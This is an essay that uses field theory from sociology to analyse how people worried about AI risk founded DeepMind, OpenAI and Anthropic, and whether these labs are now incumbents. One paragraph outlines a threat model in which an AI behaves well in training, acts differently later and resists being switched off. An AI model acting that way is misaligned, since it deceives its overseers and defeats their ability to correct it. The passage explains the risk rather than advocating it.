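# DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic: how people worried about AI risk founded the labs that came to lead AI development

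## What field theory means by incumbents and challengers

DeepMind (founded in 2010), OpenAI (2015) and Anthropic (2021) develop some of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. People who thought advanced AI could cause a catastrophe helped to found all three or were among their first funders. Campaigners against an industrial hazard usually try to change the industry from outside, but some of those who raised the alarm about AI went on to lead the industry's top firms. It is therefore unclear whether AI safety, the effort to prevent such a catastrophe, is a cause that challenges those firms or a faction inside them.

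The sociologists Neil Fligstein and Doug McAdam developed a theory of how some groups come to dominate an area of social life, which they call a field, and how others unseat them. They had noticed that scholars of business and scholars of social movements were using different terms to describe how groups manoeuvre for advantage over other groups. They published the theory first in an article, *Toward a General Theory of Strategic Action Fields* (2011), and then in a book, *A Theory of Fields* (2012). Neither deals with AI. Fligstein and McAdam briefly mention the American car industry between 1890 and 1920 as a field that was still forming, and historians and economists have recorded that industry closely enough to show how the theory works.

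### What makes a field

A strategic action field is a social arena whose members take one another into account and share an understanding of what is at stake, who holds power and what the rules are. The members may be individuals, companies or governments. Membership depends more on whom the members treat as peers and rivals than on any official category. Fligstein and McAdam point out that the roughly 2,500 four-year colleges in the United States do not ordinarily form one field, because each college competes with the smaller set it compares itself to. A field's boundaries also depend on the issue. If Congress threatened the tax status of every college, all 2,500 would form a single field until the fight ended.

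Four kinds of understanding hold a field together:

- Members agree on what the contest is about, even if they think the winners take too much. Early carmakers had not got that far. As Flink shows in *The Car Culture*, Americans were predicting a cheap car for the masses soon after 1900, while the average price of cars from one association of manufacturers rose from $1,170 in 1903 to $1,784 in 1905.
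- Members know who has power and where they themselves stand, so each can tell its friends from its competitors.
- Members know which tactics the others will regard as legitimate. Carmakers of the time sold for cash, and at the end of 1904 the trade paper *Motor World* warned that any departure from the cash system would "invite disaster".
- Members have a frame for interpreting one another's moves. Fligstein and McAdam do not expect everyone to hold the same one. Powerful members tend to adopt a view of the field that flatters them, and weaker members an oppositional view.

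Sociologists had often grouped all this under the term "institutional logic". Fligstein and McAdam think the term suggests far more agreement than most fields contain. In their view, members compete for position constantly, even in quiet periods.

### Incumbents, challengers and governance units

An incumbent is an actor with disproportionate influence in a field, and the field's rules and purposes tend to reflect its interests. A challenger has little influence but can usually describe a different way of organizing the field. Fligstein and McAdam took the distinction from William Gamson, a scholar of protest who wrote about challengers and "members" in 1975.

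Challengers in field theory usually conform, take what they can get and wait for an opening rather than rebel. According to Fligstein's *The Theory of Fields and Its Application to Corporate Governance* (2016), they do this because they fear retribution from incumbents or see little chance of changing the order soon. They also depend for their survival on the arrangement they would like to replace, so they could lose their place in it if a revolt failed.

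Many fields also contain a governance unit, an internal body such as a trade association that oversees compliance with the rules. Fligstein and McAdam argue that it nearly always protects the incumbents, although its official purpose is to serve everyone. It spares incumbents the daily work of managing the field, and it makes the existing rules look natural, partly by supplying the standard information that all members rely on. It also maintains contacts with officials who can help in a crisis.

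The car industry had a governance unit of this kind in the Association of Licensed Automobile Manufacturers. The association claimed that a patent granted to the inventor George Selden in 1895 covered every car with an internal combustion engine. Its members paid royalties on favourable terms, and it could refuse to license other firms. Henry Ford refused to pay, and the association sued. It won in 1909, but Ford won on appeal two years later, which freed all carmakers from the fees, according to the Henry Ford museum's record of the case, *Court Decision and Opinion by the United States Circuit Court*.

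Ford's part in this shows that it can be hard to say whether a firm is a challenger. "We were the underdog and had the public sympathy," Henry Ford recalled in a remark that the company quotes in its account of the lawsuit. He was the underdog against the association, which controlled the licences and had the first court on its side. But by the time of the 1909 ruling, the company was setting sales records with the Model T, and it had built nearly 90,000 vehicles during the case. It had little influence over the rules but already had a lot over the market. Fligstein and McAdam's definitions rest mainly on influence, so neither a firm's description of itself as an outsider nor its founders' sincerity can settle whether it is an incumbent or a challenger.

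A settlement is a period, after a time of conflict or formation, in which members broadly accept a field's rules and ranking. They know the order and expect it to last, though they may resent it. Klepper's figures in *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital* (2001) show the car industry settling into a ranking. The number of manufacturers peaked at 272 in 1909 and had fallen to 9 by 1941. Ford and General Motors made 38% of the industry's output in 1911 and more than 60% by the 1920s. After 1930 those two and Chrysler together made over 80%. Only 15 new firms entered between 1923 and 1966. These figures leave little doubt about who the incumbents were, though they don't directly measure whether the remaining firms agreed on the rules.

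Fligstein and McAdam argue that settlements break down mostly because of shocks from neighbouring fields, and that incumbents usually survive. Incumbents can do so by offering concessions to a challenger or even bringing it into the ruling group, which the two sociologists count as an adjustment. They reserve the word "transformation" for cases in which power changes hands and the challengers' idea of the field replaces the old one. By this definition, a movement whose members have won senior posts in an industry has not necessarily transformed it.

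### How new fields form

Fligstein and McAdam call what exists before a field forms "unorganised social space". Several groups see an opportunity, but they disagree about what it is, who should control it and what the rules should be. Fligstein and McAdam compare this stage to the birth of a social movement, because so much depends on persuasion. People who can offer others a common identity and a reason to cooperate have unusual influence, and a coalition of poorer groups sometimes beats richer ones. Starting resources still matter, since a hierarchy is likely when one group begins with much more than the rest, while several evenly matched groups tend to form a coalition.

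Fligstein suggests that almost all the real opportunities to innovate in a field come when it is forming. If he is right, a group that wants to shape the rules of a new industry has a strong reason to enter before others set them.

Fligstein and McAdam propose that new fields tend to arise close to existing ones, and that migrants from existing groups, or offshoots of them, tend to fill them. The early car industry fits this pattern well. In Cleveland, carriage and bicycle manufacturers were the best equipped to switch to making cars, according to Case Western Reserve University's *automotive industry*. Alexander Winton's company already made bicycles with chain drives, wire-spoke wheels with rubber tyres, and tubular steel frames. He added an internal combustion engine, showed the car to newspapermen in 1896 and incorporated a car company the next year.

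Klepper's data allow a rougher test on the whole industry. He traced the origins of all 725 firms that entered it between 1895 and 1966:

| Origin of the firm | Number |
|---|---|
| Existing firms that moved in from another business | 120 |
| New firms whose founders had headed other businesses | 108 |
| Spinoffs, with a founder who had worked for or founded an earlier car firm | 145 |
| All others | 352 |

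Migrants and offshoots made up just over half of the entrants. Investors or junior employees from related industries started most of the rest, and some of those employees were arguably migrants too. Over time, spinoffs became more common relative to firms with roots in other businesses. Firms in the first three rows of the table were considerably more likely to survive for many years than firms in the last row.

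The spinoffs are the most relevant to AI, since Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. Olds, Cadillac, Ford and the firm that grew from Buick into General Motors produced 22 spinoffs, and those produced 19 more. In a later paper, *Disagreements, Spinoffs, and the Evolution of Detroit as the Capital* (2007), Klepper explained the pattern with a theory in which employees leave to found a rival because they disagree with the firm they work for. The founders of such a company start out as critics of an incumbent, but they use its know-how in the same business and compete for the same customers. Klepper wanted to explain why the industry gathered around Detroit. He did not ask whether the dissenters ran their companies any differently, which is the harder question to answer about the AI labs.

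### Fields inside fields

Fligstein and McAdam compare fields to Russian dolls, with smaller fields nested inside larger ones. An office is a field in which colleagues compete and cooperate. It belongs to a division, which competes with other divisions for the company's money, and the company competes with its rivals in an industry. *Organizations and strategic action fields*, a commentary on their book, highlights their statement that "[e]ach plant and office is a strategic action field in its own right."

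A company is therefore both a field and a member of a field. General Motors began in 1908 as a merger of several carmakers. Buick and Cadillac had been independent members of the industry, but within General Motors they depended on its management for resources. Chevrolet started as a spinoff from General Motors, which later bought it and used it to overtake Ford.

A group's rank at one level is a poor guide to its rank at another. A safety team might have almost no say inside a company that dominates its industry, or it might run a company that hardly anyone outside has heard of. Anyone who claims that safety-minded people "have power" in AI has to specify the level.

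Several groups of similar strength can also share control of a field by forming a dominant coalition. Fligstein and McAdam suggest that it makes more sense to picture such a coalition facing a less organised opposition than to classify each actor as an incumbent or a challenger. A handful of large firms is not automatically a coalition, because the term implies an alliance based on some shared interest or identity. The licensed carmakers of 1903 had such an alliance, because they had agreed to enforce a patent together. The combined market share of Ford, General Motors and Chrysler in the 1930s would not by itself show that they had one.

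### Two fields in AI

Applying Fligstein and McAdam's theory to AI requires first deciding which field is in question. There are at least two, though Fligstein and McAdam do not propose this division themselves.

One field is frontier AI development. Its members are the frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. They compete for computing power, researchers, investment and customers, and they watch one another's releases closely. A lab rises in this field when its models are more capable than its rivals' or it can afford to train larger ones.

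The other field is the AI safety movement, made up of the researchers, funders, campaigners and writers who work inside and outside companies to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. Its members also compete for grants, for governments' attention and to have their account of the danger accepted. Researchers can have high standing in this field without having trained a large model, and wealth doesn't guarantee a company high standing.

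Motorists in the early 1900s had a field of this sort, separate from the carmakers'. Flink describes how a wealthy New York set founded the Automobile Club of America in 1899 to represent drivers across the country. In 1902 the elite city clubs sponsored a national federation, the American Automobile Association, which they expected to control. Cheaper local clubs with open membership soon filled it with middle-class drivers, and in 1908 the New York club left. This was a change of incumbents in the motorists' field, not a contest over who made or sold the most cars. The two fields were still closely connected, and from 1905 the association and a manufacturers' body campaigned together for a national motor vehicle law.

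The parallel is limited because motorists wanted more cars, while the AI safety movement fears what the labs are building. The anti-speeding societies of the time are a closer match, but even they tended to accept cars. In 1902 the lawyer for the Long Island Protective Society, one of the fiercest of these groups, said that it was not hostile to cars and that many of its members drove them.

The AI safety movement's central worry is that people will build AI systems more capable than themselves and then fail to control them. Engineers train such a system by adjusting an enormous number of internal values until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can yet reliably tell from those values what aims it has acquired. It might behave well during training and differently afterwards. If it could also out-plan the people in charge of it, a mistaken aim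 would be dangerous, because almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and when nobody can interfere or switch the system off. People might notice the error too late to correct it. Many in the movement also worry about deliberate misuse, and about competition, since a company that stops to check its system may lose ground to one that does not. They disagree, often sharply, about how likely all this is and whether the right response is to build such systems carefully, regulate them or stop building them.

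The labels "incumbent" and "challenger" are hard to apply to AI safety because people can belong to both the safety movement and the frontier AI field. The founder of a frontier lab may be a leading figure in the movement, and a safety researcher may work for a company that others in the movement want to shut down. Supporters of AI safety may now be challengers in frontier AI, with little influence over how the labs compete and a desire for the field to run on different terms. They may instead be an insider faction that shares the movement's aims but works inside the dominant companies and depends on their resources. Or they may be incumbents in one field or respect and challengers in another, a case that the theory's basic definitions do not resolve.

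## How fear of AI led to the founding of the three labs

### DeepMind

Of DeepMind's three founders, Shane Legg left the clearest record of worrying about AI. He was a software engineer when he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and decided there was an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. According to a 2023 profile in TIME, he took the forecast seriously enough to go back to university in 2003, where he wrote a doctoral thesis called "Machine Super Intelligence". The thesis won him the $10,000 Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence Prize, according to The Lecture List's notice for one of his talks, *Machine super intelligence*. The Singularity Institute was a small American nonprofit co-founded by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. He and his colleagues argued that a machine far more intelligent than people would probably destroy humanity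 unless its makers first worked out how to make it "friendly".

Legg gave the talk in London on 31 October 2009, at an event held by the UK Transhumanist Association, a group interested in using technology to extend human abilities. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) described his last slide. Legg assumed that by the early 2020s desktop computers would be far faster, researchers would have powerful algorithms for layered neural networks, and neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would then be building brain-like AI, and the most promising would get time on supercomputers a thousand times faster than the desktops. But there would still be "no practical theory of Friendly AI", so a program could pass human intelligence before anyone knew how to make it safe.

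About a year later Legg co-founded a company to build such a machine. He had already explained why in an August 2009 blog post, which *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI* quotes. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that could do practically any intellectual task a person can. As Legg understood it, the Singularity Institute thought AGI so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated project, working towards a provably correct design, could produce a safe one. Legg thought relying on a single project meant almost certain failure. He preferred a parent organisation that would back several teams and drop those that stalled. It would develop general ideas about safety in the background until one team made serious progress, and only then concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible.

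Legg still held this view after DeepMind was running. In a 2011 interview he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", slightly ahead of an engineered pathogen. He put the chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate. When the interviewer asked whether researchers should solve safety before they tried to build AGI, Legg called it a chicken-and-egg problem, because they could hardly make something safe before they understood how it would work. His argument assumes that theory alone won't get very far, since researchers could in principle study how an AGI might work without building one.

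Demis Hassabis, whom Legg met at University College London in 2009, had been planning to build AI for much longer. He was a chess prodigy who became a video-game designer and then a neuroscientist. Hodson reports in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis told a Japanese board-game master in 1997 that he would one day build a program to beat the best human Go player. An old Cambridge acquaintance told Hodson that Hassabis already had a career plan at 20 and had probably started his games studio just to learn how to manage a company. He took a doctorate in neuroscience to understand the brain. He officially founded DeepMind on 15 November 2010 with Legg and a friend, Mustafa Suleyman. Its mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else.

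Nothing in that mission refers to danger. According to a review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, Hassabis thinks of himself as a pure scientist and wants to surpass Newton and Einstein. He did have an idea of how to keep AI safe, though it was closer to the Singularity Institute's than to Legg's. Mallaby writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd" but imagined gathering an elite group of scientists at a secluded research centre to build a safe superintelligence. People compared this idea to the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs.

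DeepMind found its first big investor through the Singularity community. Yudkowsky's institute organized the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that the technology investor Peter Thiel helped to fund. By Hodson's account, Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation to speak there in August 2010, mainly because he wanted one minute with Thiel. Hagey (2025) credits Yudkowsky with helping to connect the two. Hassabis spoke to Thiel at a party at Thiel's house. He knew that Thiel loved chess, so he talked about how good players use the bishop and the knight differently although the pieces have the same value. Thiel agreed to meet the founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million, according to Business Insider, which cites a *New York Times* account. Hodson gives Thiel's share of a £2 million total as £1.4 million, which is roughly the same sum at 2010 exchange rates.

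Thiel does not seem to have invested out of fear. He had told the 2009 summit that his biggest worry was that the Singularity, the moment when self-improving machines surpass human intelligence, would take too long to arrive. He thought the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline. According to Mallaby's history, he also liked DeepMind because hardly anyone else believed in AGI, and by late 2012 he had stopped investing because the company had become too expensive and, in his view, too mainstream.

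Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, came closer to being an investor driven by fear of AI. In a May 2011 conversation with Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, he put the probability that an AGI disaster would kill everyone "in double digits" and compared preventing it to defusing a bomb, according to their edited transcript, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011). He wanted many more safety-conscious research groups, commercial or not, and knew of only two to five. But he was not one of DeepMind's original backers. Correcting a claim that he and Thiel funded the company, Tallinn said his investment fund skipped the first round, joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1%. He also served as an investor director of DeepMind, according to the biography in *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat* (2020), and co-founded two organisations that study or campaign on risks to human survival.

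Fear of AI explains why Legg thought DeepMind's work was urgent, and probably why Tallinn bought a small stake. It explains much less about Hassabis, who had been preparing to build AGI for over a decade and would very likely have tried even if he had never met anyone from the safety movement. Thiel put up most of the first money, and fear of AI explains almost nothing about his involvement. The movement contributed more by running the conference where Hassabis, then a little-known neuroscientist, could reach Thiel, a billionaire who took AGI seriously when most AI researchers did not. Legg told TIME that he used to bring up AGI and its risks with job applicants partly because so many people found the idea "completely bonkers".

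### OpenAI

Elon Musk also invested in DeepMind. In the usual telling, he told Hassabis that a Mars colony would let people escape disasters on Earth, Hassabis answered that this would work only if superintelligent machines did not follow them there, and Musk then invested to be closer to the technology. Google bought DeepMind for $600 million in January 2014, and Musk tried to buy it himself but failed. The *Book review* of Mallaby's history says that Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. Mallaby writes that Musk was still bitter a year later and was calling Hassabis an evil genius, citing a computer game of that name that Hassabis had once worked on.

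Musk says OpenAI exists because he came to believe that Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, did not take AI safety seriously enough. He told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that the two used to talk about the subject late into the night. At one of Musk's birthday parties, Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital forms of life, and Musk later described the insult as the last straw. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) places the exchange at his 44th birthday party in July 2015, while Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson dates it to 2013. If the later date is right, the quarrel cannot have started OpenAI, because Sam Altman had already proposed an AI lab to Musk in May 2015.

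Altman's proposal is public because Musk later sued him and OpenAI. Oliver Habryka compiled the correspondence from court filings and OpenAI's blog posts as the *OpenAI email archives*. The emails are better evidence of motive than later interviews because the writers were making decisions at the time and were not yet trying to win a lawsuit. But only some of the emails have been published, and both sides had reason to choose ones that helped them.

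Altman ran Y Combinator (YC), a firm that invests in start-ups. On 25 May 2015 he wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that YC start a "Manhattan Project for AI" and thought it could recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers. A nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, and the researchers would be paid much as they might be at a start-up. Musk replied that it was "probably worth a conversation".

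Altman had an obvious reason to mention Google, because he was pitching to Musk, a rich man who had recently lost DeepMind to it. Musk's later emails show his own feelings more clearly. In February 2016, two months after OpenAI's launch, he told co-founder Greg Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

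"Safety" in these emails usually means that no single company or person should control AGI. In June 2015 Altman wrote that the lab's mission would be to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", because a distributed future seemed safest to him. He also wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement". Yet he proposed quite concentrated control of the technology. A foundation would own it, and five people would decide what was good for the world when that was unclear: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied that he agreed with all of it.

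The founders also discussed the safety movement's greatest fear, an AI that nobody could control. In November 2015 Altman proposed bylaws that would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. In January 2016 someone whose name is redacted in the court papers warned Musk that giving AI away could make the world less safe. Ilya Sutskever, the scientist Altman and Musk had most wanted to recruit, replied to his colleagues that the worry was real if progress came suddenly and a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one. OpenAI should therefore become less open as it got closer to building AI, he argued, and the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed. He considered sharing the science right for the moment, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" to Sutskever's message.

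The nonprofit form was mostly Altman's idea. When he set out the plan on 20 November 2015, Musk replied that the structure did not seem optimal and that an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better. OpenAI has since published that reply as part of its case against Musk. OpenAI says that a nonprofit seemed right at the time but could not attract the capital the mission needed. By the announcement on 11 December, the founders were presenting the nonprofit form as an advantage. In the draft that Musk and Altman exchanged three days earlier, they described a research company "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns".

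They also announced $1 billion in funding commitments. Musk had suggested the figure because he thought the $100 million in an early plan would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He told Brockman he would cover whatever others did not provide. OpenAI named Musk, Altman, Brockman, Thiel and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman among its donors and said it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the total in the next few years. In February 2016, Altman asked Musk for $20 million a year for three years, according to a message in Tech Emails' index of trial exhibits. That September, Altman forwarded Musk draft terms under which Microsoft would supply $60 million of computing for $10 million in return for help promoting its cloud service.

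OpenAI was competing with DeepMind for researchers even as it launched. On the morning of the announcement, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had agreed to join, and asked whether he could raise salaries by $100,000 to $200,000. Brockman later reported that each founding researcher had accepted $175,000 and received another $100,000 the day after the launch, along with 0.25% of YC's stock. Facebook's AI lab had verbally offered one of them, Wojciech Zaremba, about $1.25 million a year. Brockman calculated that the stock might eventually be worth around $1.5 million, which narrows the gap. Even so, several researchers had clearly passed up money, and Altman reported them saying that DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side.

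So money explains little about why researchers joined OpenAI. Fear explains more, but they chiefly feared particular people controlling AGI, and Musk's fear is hard to separate from his having lost the company those people ran. One commenter on the email archives argued that even if Page had never insulted him, Musk would have found some other fault with his competitors, because people like Musk want to do the most important thing and believe they can do it better than anyone else. The emails don't rule that out. But if Musk had cared only about beating Google, he would have had little reason to fund a nonprofit whose structure he disliked and whose research he could not sell.

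### Anthropic

Dario Amodei, who would lead the founding of Anthropic ten years later, also took part in Karnofsky's 2011 call with Tallinn. He was the most sceptical of the three about the Singularity Institute. He said the idea of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI was so vague that it would most likely not apply at all to what actually happened. He thought the danger might not exist, or might look very different from the one Tallinn imagined, and that the steps people took to prevent it might be the ones that caused it. Karnofsky suggested that a group with real insight into AGI ought to be able to make useful products, such as translation software, along the way. The group would gain profits and prestige, and would learn from the products whether its ideas were any good. Tallinn agreed that this was an obvious tactic for a commercial start-up.

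Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and left at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. In 2021, seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites several former employees who said the group left mainly because they felt that OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough, and because they did not trust those leaders to control such a powerful technology. Some of them also said that personal conflict between Altman and Dario Amodei played a part.

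A *Wall Street Journal* investigation put much more weight on personal tensions. The version that To Vima republished traced them to 2016 and a group house on Delano Avenue in San Francisco, where the Amodeis were living. Dario Amodei was a key figure behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that made OpenAI well known, and tried to minimize Brockman's influence over them. He also repeatedly felt sidelined, for example when colleagues left him out of a meeting with Barack Obama, according to The Decoder's summary, *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's tobacco industry approach*.

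Another summary, Hvylya's *Shouting matches and power plays*, describes a confrontation in a conference room in which Altman accused the Amodeis of plotting against him by encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback. When another executive came in and denied knowing about this, Altman denied having made the accusation, and the Amodeis began shouting at him.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence about OpenAI. It comes largely from people speaking to reporters years later, when the two companies were bitter competitors and each had an interest in how the split looked. Amodei now talks about the split mostly in terms of trust. In a 2026 interview he said that some people in the industry "don't do the right thing on their own", and that the trustworthy companies should band together until the others have little choice but to adopt the same standards. He has also said that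 he is at peace with the two companies going their separate ways, and that "We'll see who wins in the market" (Business Today, *Why argue with someone when you don't have*, 2026).

The safety explanation and the personal one overlap more than the competing accounts suggest. The dispute in the conference room was about honesty, and somebody who believes that a company may soon control a dangerous technology will treat its chief executive's honesty as a safety question. A feud alone could explain why the Amodeis left, but not why, as Nolan reports, most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, or why the company had a safety team before it had a product. Many of those employees also belonged to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and had come to rank AI among the world's most neglected risks.

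Tallinn, who feared extinction from AI, led Anthropic's opening funding round of $124 million, announced in May 2021. He had played a smaller part at DeepMind, where he invested late and held about 1% of the company. Anthropic's other first investors included Moskovitz, by then a major funder of effective altruist causes, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google.

Concern about safety explains the founding of Anthropic better than that of DeepMind or OpenAI, but not completely. Anthropic's seven founders, who thought OpenAI was careless, could have gone to a university, a research nonprofit or a campaign. Instead they set up a company to train large language models, the kind of work that Amodei had just been fighting to control at OpenAI. Scientific ambition and the wish to run such a project themselves explain that choice at least as well as fear does. It is harder to judge how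 much the hope of getting rich mattered, because a company's later value is weak evidence of what its founders wanted, and in early 2021 chatbots were not yet a mass-market business.

### How distrust of one lab led to the next

In his first email to Musk, Altman argued for founding an AI lab because nobody could stop AGI from being built and the people most likely to build it were the wrong ones. Anyone who agrees has a strong reason to start a rival lab, even though it means more competition, if they also believe that the first to build AGI will have great power over what follows. But once the new lab does well, its own leaders become the people most likely to build AGI, and someone who distrusts them can use the same argument to start another.

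Each assumption can be challenged. People who believe AGI is inevitable may help make it so by building it. Those who judge a lab's leaders unfit would usually like to take their place. The new lab's founders may be no better, and outsiders can rarely tell in advance. Legg saw part of the problem in the 2011 interview. He thought too few people worried about AI, but he also feared that when companies and governments started to worry, they might "secretly panic" and begin an arms race.

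Within two years, OpenAI's founders were making the same argument about each other. In 2017 they were negotiating a new structure for the lab, and Musk wanted control. Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They said they shared his concern that Hassabis could create such a dictatorship, and that it would therefore be a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. They also told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement during the negotiations, did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and wondered whether AGI was really his main motivation.

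Musk left OpenAI's board the next year. In December 2018, according to the Tech Emails index, he wrote that "humanity's future is in the hands of Demis". Brockman stayed with Altman, while Musk, the Amodeis and eventually Sutskever started their own companies.

| New company | Whose leadership its founders distrusted | Their earlier tie to that lab |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2015) | Hassabis at DeepMind and Page at Google | Musk had invested in DeepMind and tried to buy it |
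| Anthropic (2021) | Altman and Brockman at OpenAI | All seven founders had worked there |
| xAI (2023) | Altman at OpenAI | Musk had co-founded and helped to fund it |
| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | Probably Altman at OpenAI | Sutskever had co-founded it |

DeepMind is missing from the first column because it did not break away from another AI lab. Legg disagreed with the Singularity Institute about method, but he had no dispute with the leaders of a competing lab. Klepper classified carmakers and never applied his categories to AI, but under them DeepMind would count as a new firm whose founder had headed another business, since Hassabis had run a games studio. Anthropic fits Klepper's description of a spinoff. OpenAI is harder to place because Musk had invested in DeepMind but had not worked there, while others on the founding team had worked in AI research at Google.

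Hassabis saw OpenAI's founding as a betrayal. Mallaby writes that Musk and Hoffman had attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at Musk's rocket company SpaceX, listened to DeepMind's plans, and then used what they heard to "double-cross him". OpenAI's founding also ended any real prospect of the single project that Hassabis had hoped for. In a summary above its history of the labs, which ABS News Service reprinted as *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023), the *New York Times* wrote that the people most afraid of AI had decided that they should be the ones to build it, and that distrust had then fuelled the competition between them.

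xAI fits the pattern, though fear may have had less to do with it. Fortune greeted Musk's new company in July 2023 with a headline recalling that he had once described AI as "summoning the demon". By then he had been accusing OpenAI of abandoning its purpose. On seeing that the former nonprofit had a valuation of $20 billion, he texted Altman, "This is a bait and switch." OpenAI's leaders gave their side after Musk sued. They said that he had told them they would fail, started a competitor, and gone to court once they were making progress without him. Five years separated his departure from xAI's launch, and in that time OpenAI had gone from a lab he had written off to the most famous AI company in the world. Envy would explain the timing as well as distrust does. Musk has since merged xAI into a conglomerate worth over a trillion dollars, which is difficult to square with his warnings in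 2016 against letting any one company or person control AI.

Safe Superintelligence only partly fits the pattern of labs founded out of distrust of a rival. Sutskever founded it with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI. He had expressed doubts about Altman's motives in writing in 2017, and in November 2023 he voted with other board members to dismiss Altman, though he soon regretted the vote and called for Altman's return. The new company's founders said its only goal and product would be a safe superintelligence, and that they would shield the work from short-term commercial pressure. That reads like a criticism of OpenAI, but Sutskever did not say he had left out of distrust. In his farewell message he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI under Altman's leadership. Either he was being polite or he no longer thought that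 a new lab needed an untrustworthy rival to justify it.

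## Whether the three labs are now incumbents

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all started with little and are now very large. But under the sociologists Fligstein and McAdam's definition, an incumbent needs influence over its field's rules as well as size, and it usually has a view of the field that favours its own position. Fligstein and McAdam have never classified the AI labs, so applying their definition takes some judgement.

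### From outsiders to leaders

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, which gave the lab access to Google's computers and ended its independence. Google had another AI research team, Google Brain, so DeepMind was not in charge of AI at the company. In April 2023 Google merged the two teams under Hassabis, who became responsible for its most advanced models.

OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than five months earlier, on 30 November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that the chatbot had 100 million monthly users about two months later. Google, a far bigger company, hurried out its own chatbot and then reorganised its researchers to catch up, so OpenAI had probably begun to set the terms of competition.

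Anthropic rose later, by selling to businesses, many of which use its Claude models to write software. Its revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). In the first half of 2026 its revenue was $16.3 billion, and *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that roughly 80% of this came from business customers who pay according to use. Around the end of May, Anthropic overtook OpenAI as the most valuable AI start-up, according to *Anthropic files for IPO* (Tom's Hardware). *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, 2026) attributes Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers, and warns that the lead could be fleeting.

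### Money, staff and models

Anthropic now has considerably more revenue than OpenAI, though the two grew at about the same rate in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's results come from its amended prospectus, which Rijo (2026) summarised in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. OpenAI is still private, and its figures come from people familiar with its finances, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

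| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | About 47% | Nearly 50% |
| Latest valuation | About $1.2 trillion or $1.7 trillion, depending on the share count | $1.25 trillion |

The revenue figures may not be strictly comparable, because a lab that sells its models through a partner can count either the customer's whole payment or only its own share. In *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Futurum Group expected regulators and investors to look closely at how Anthropic counts such sales.

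The stock market has set Anthropic's valuation since its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, the largest share offering in history, ahead of SpaceX's $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The price reached $114.99 on the first day of trading and closed at just over $97. By 24 November it had fallen to $81.91, below the offer price, as Faridi (2026) reported in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*. It recovered to $91.88 on 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026).

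Journalists disagree about Anthropic's total value. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, put it at $1.3 trillion after the first day, while Nolan put it at about $1.76 trillion. They probably counted the shares differently, for example by including or excluding those that employees have yet to receive. At the 4 December share price, the company is worth about $1.2 trillion using the lower count and $1.7 trillion using the higher one.

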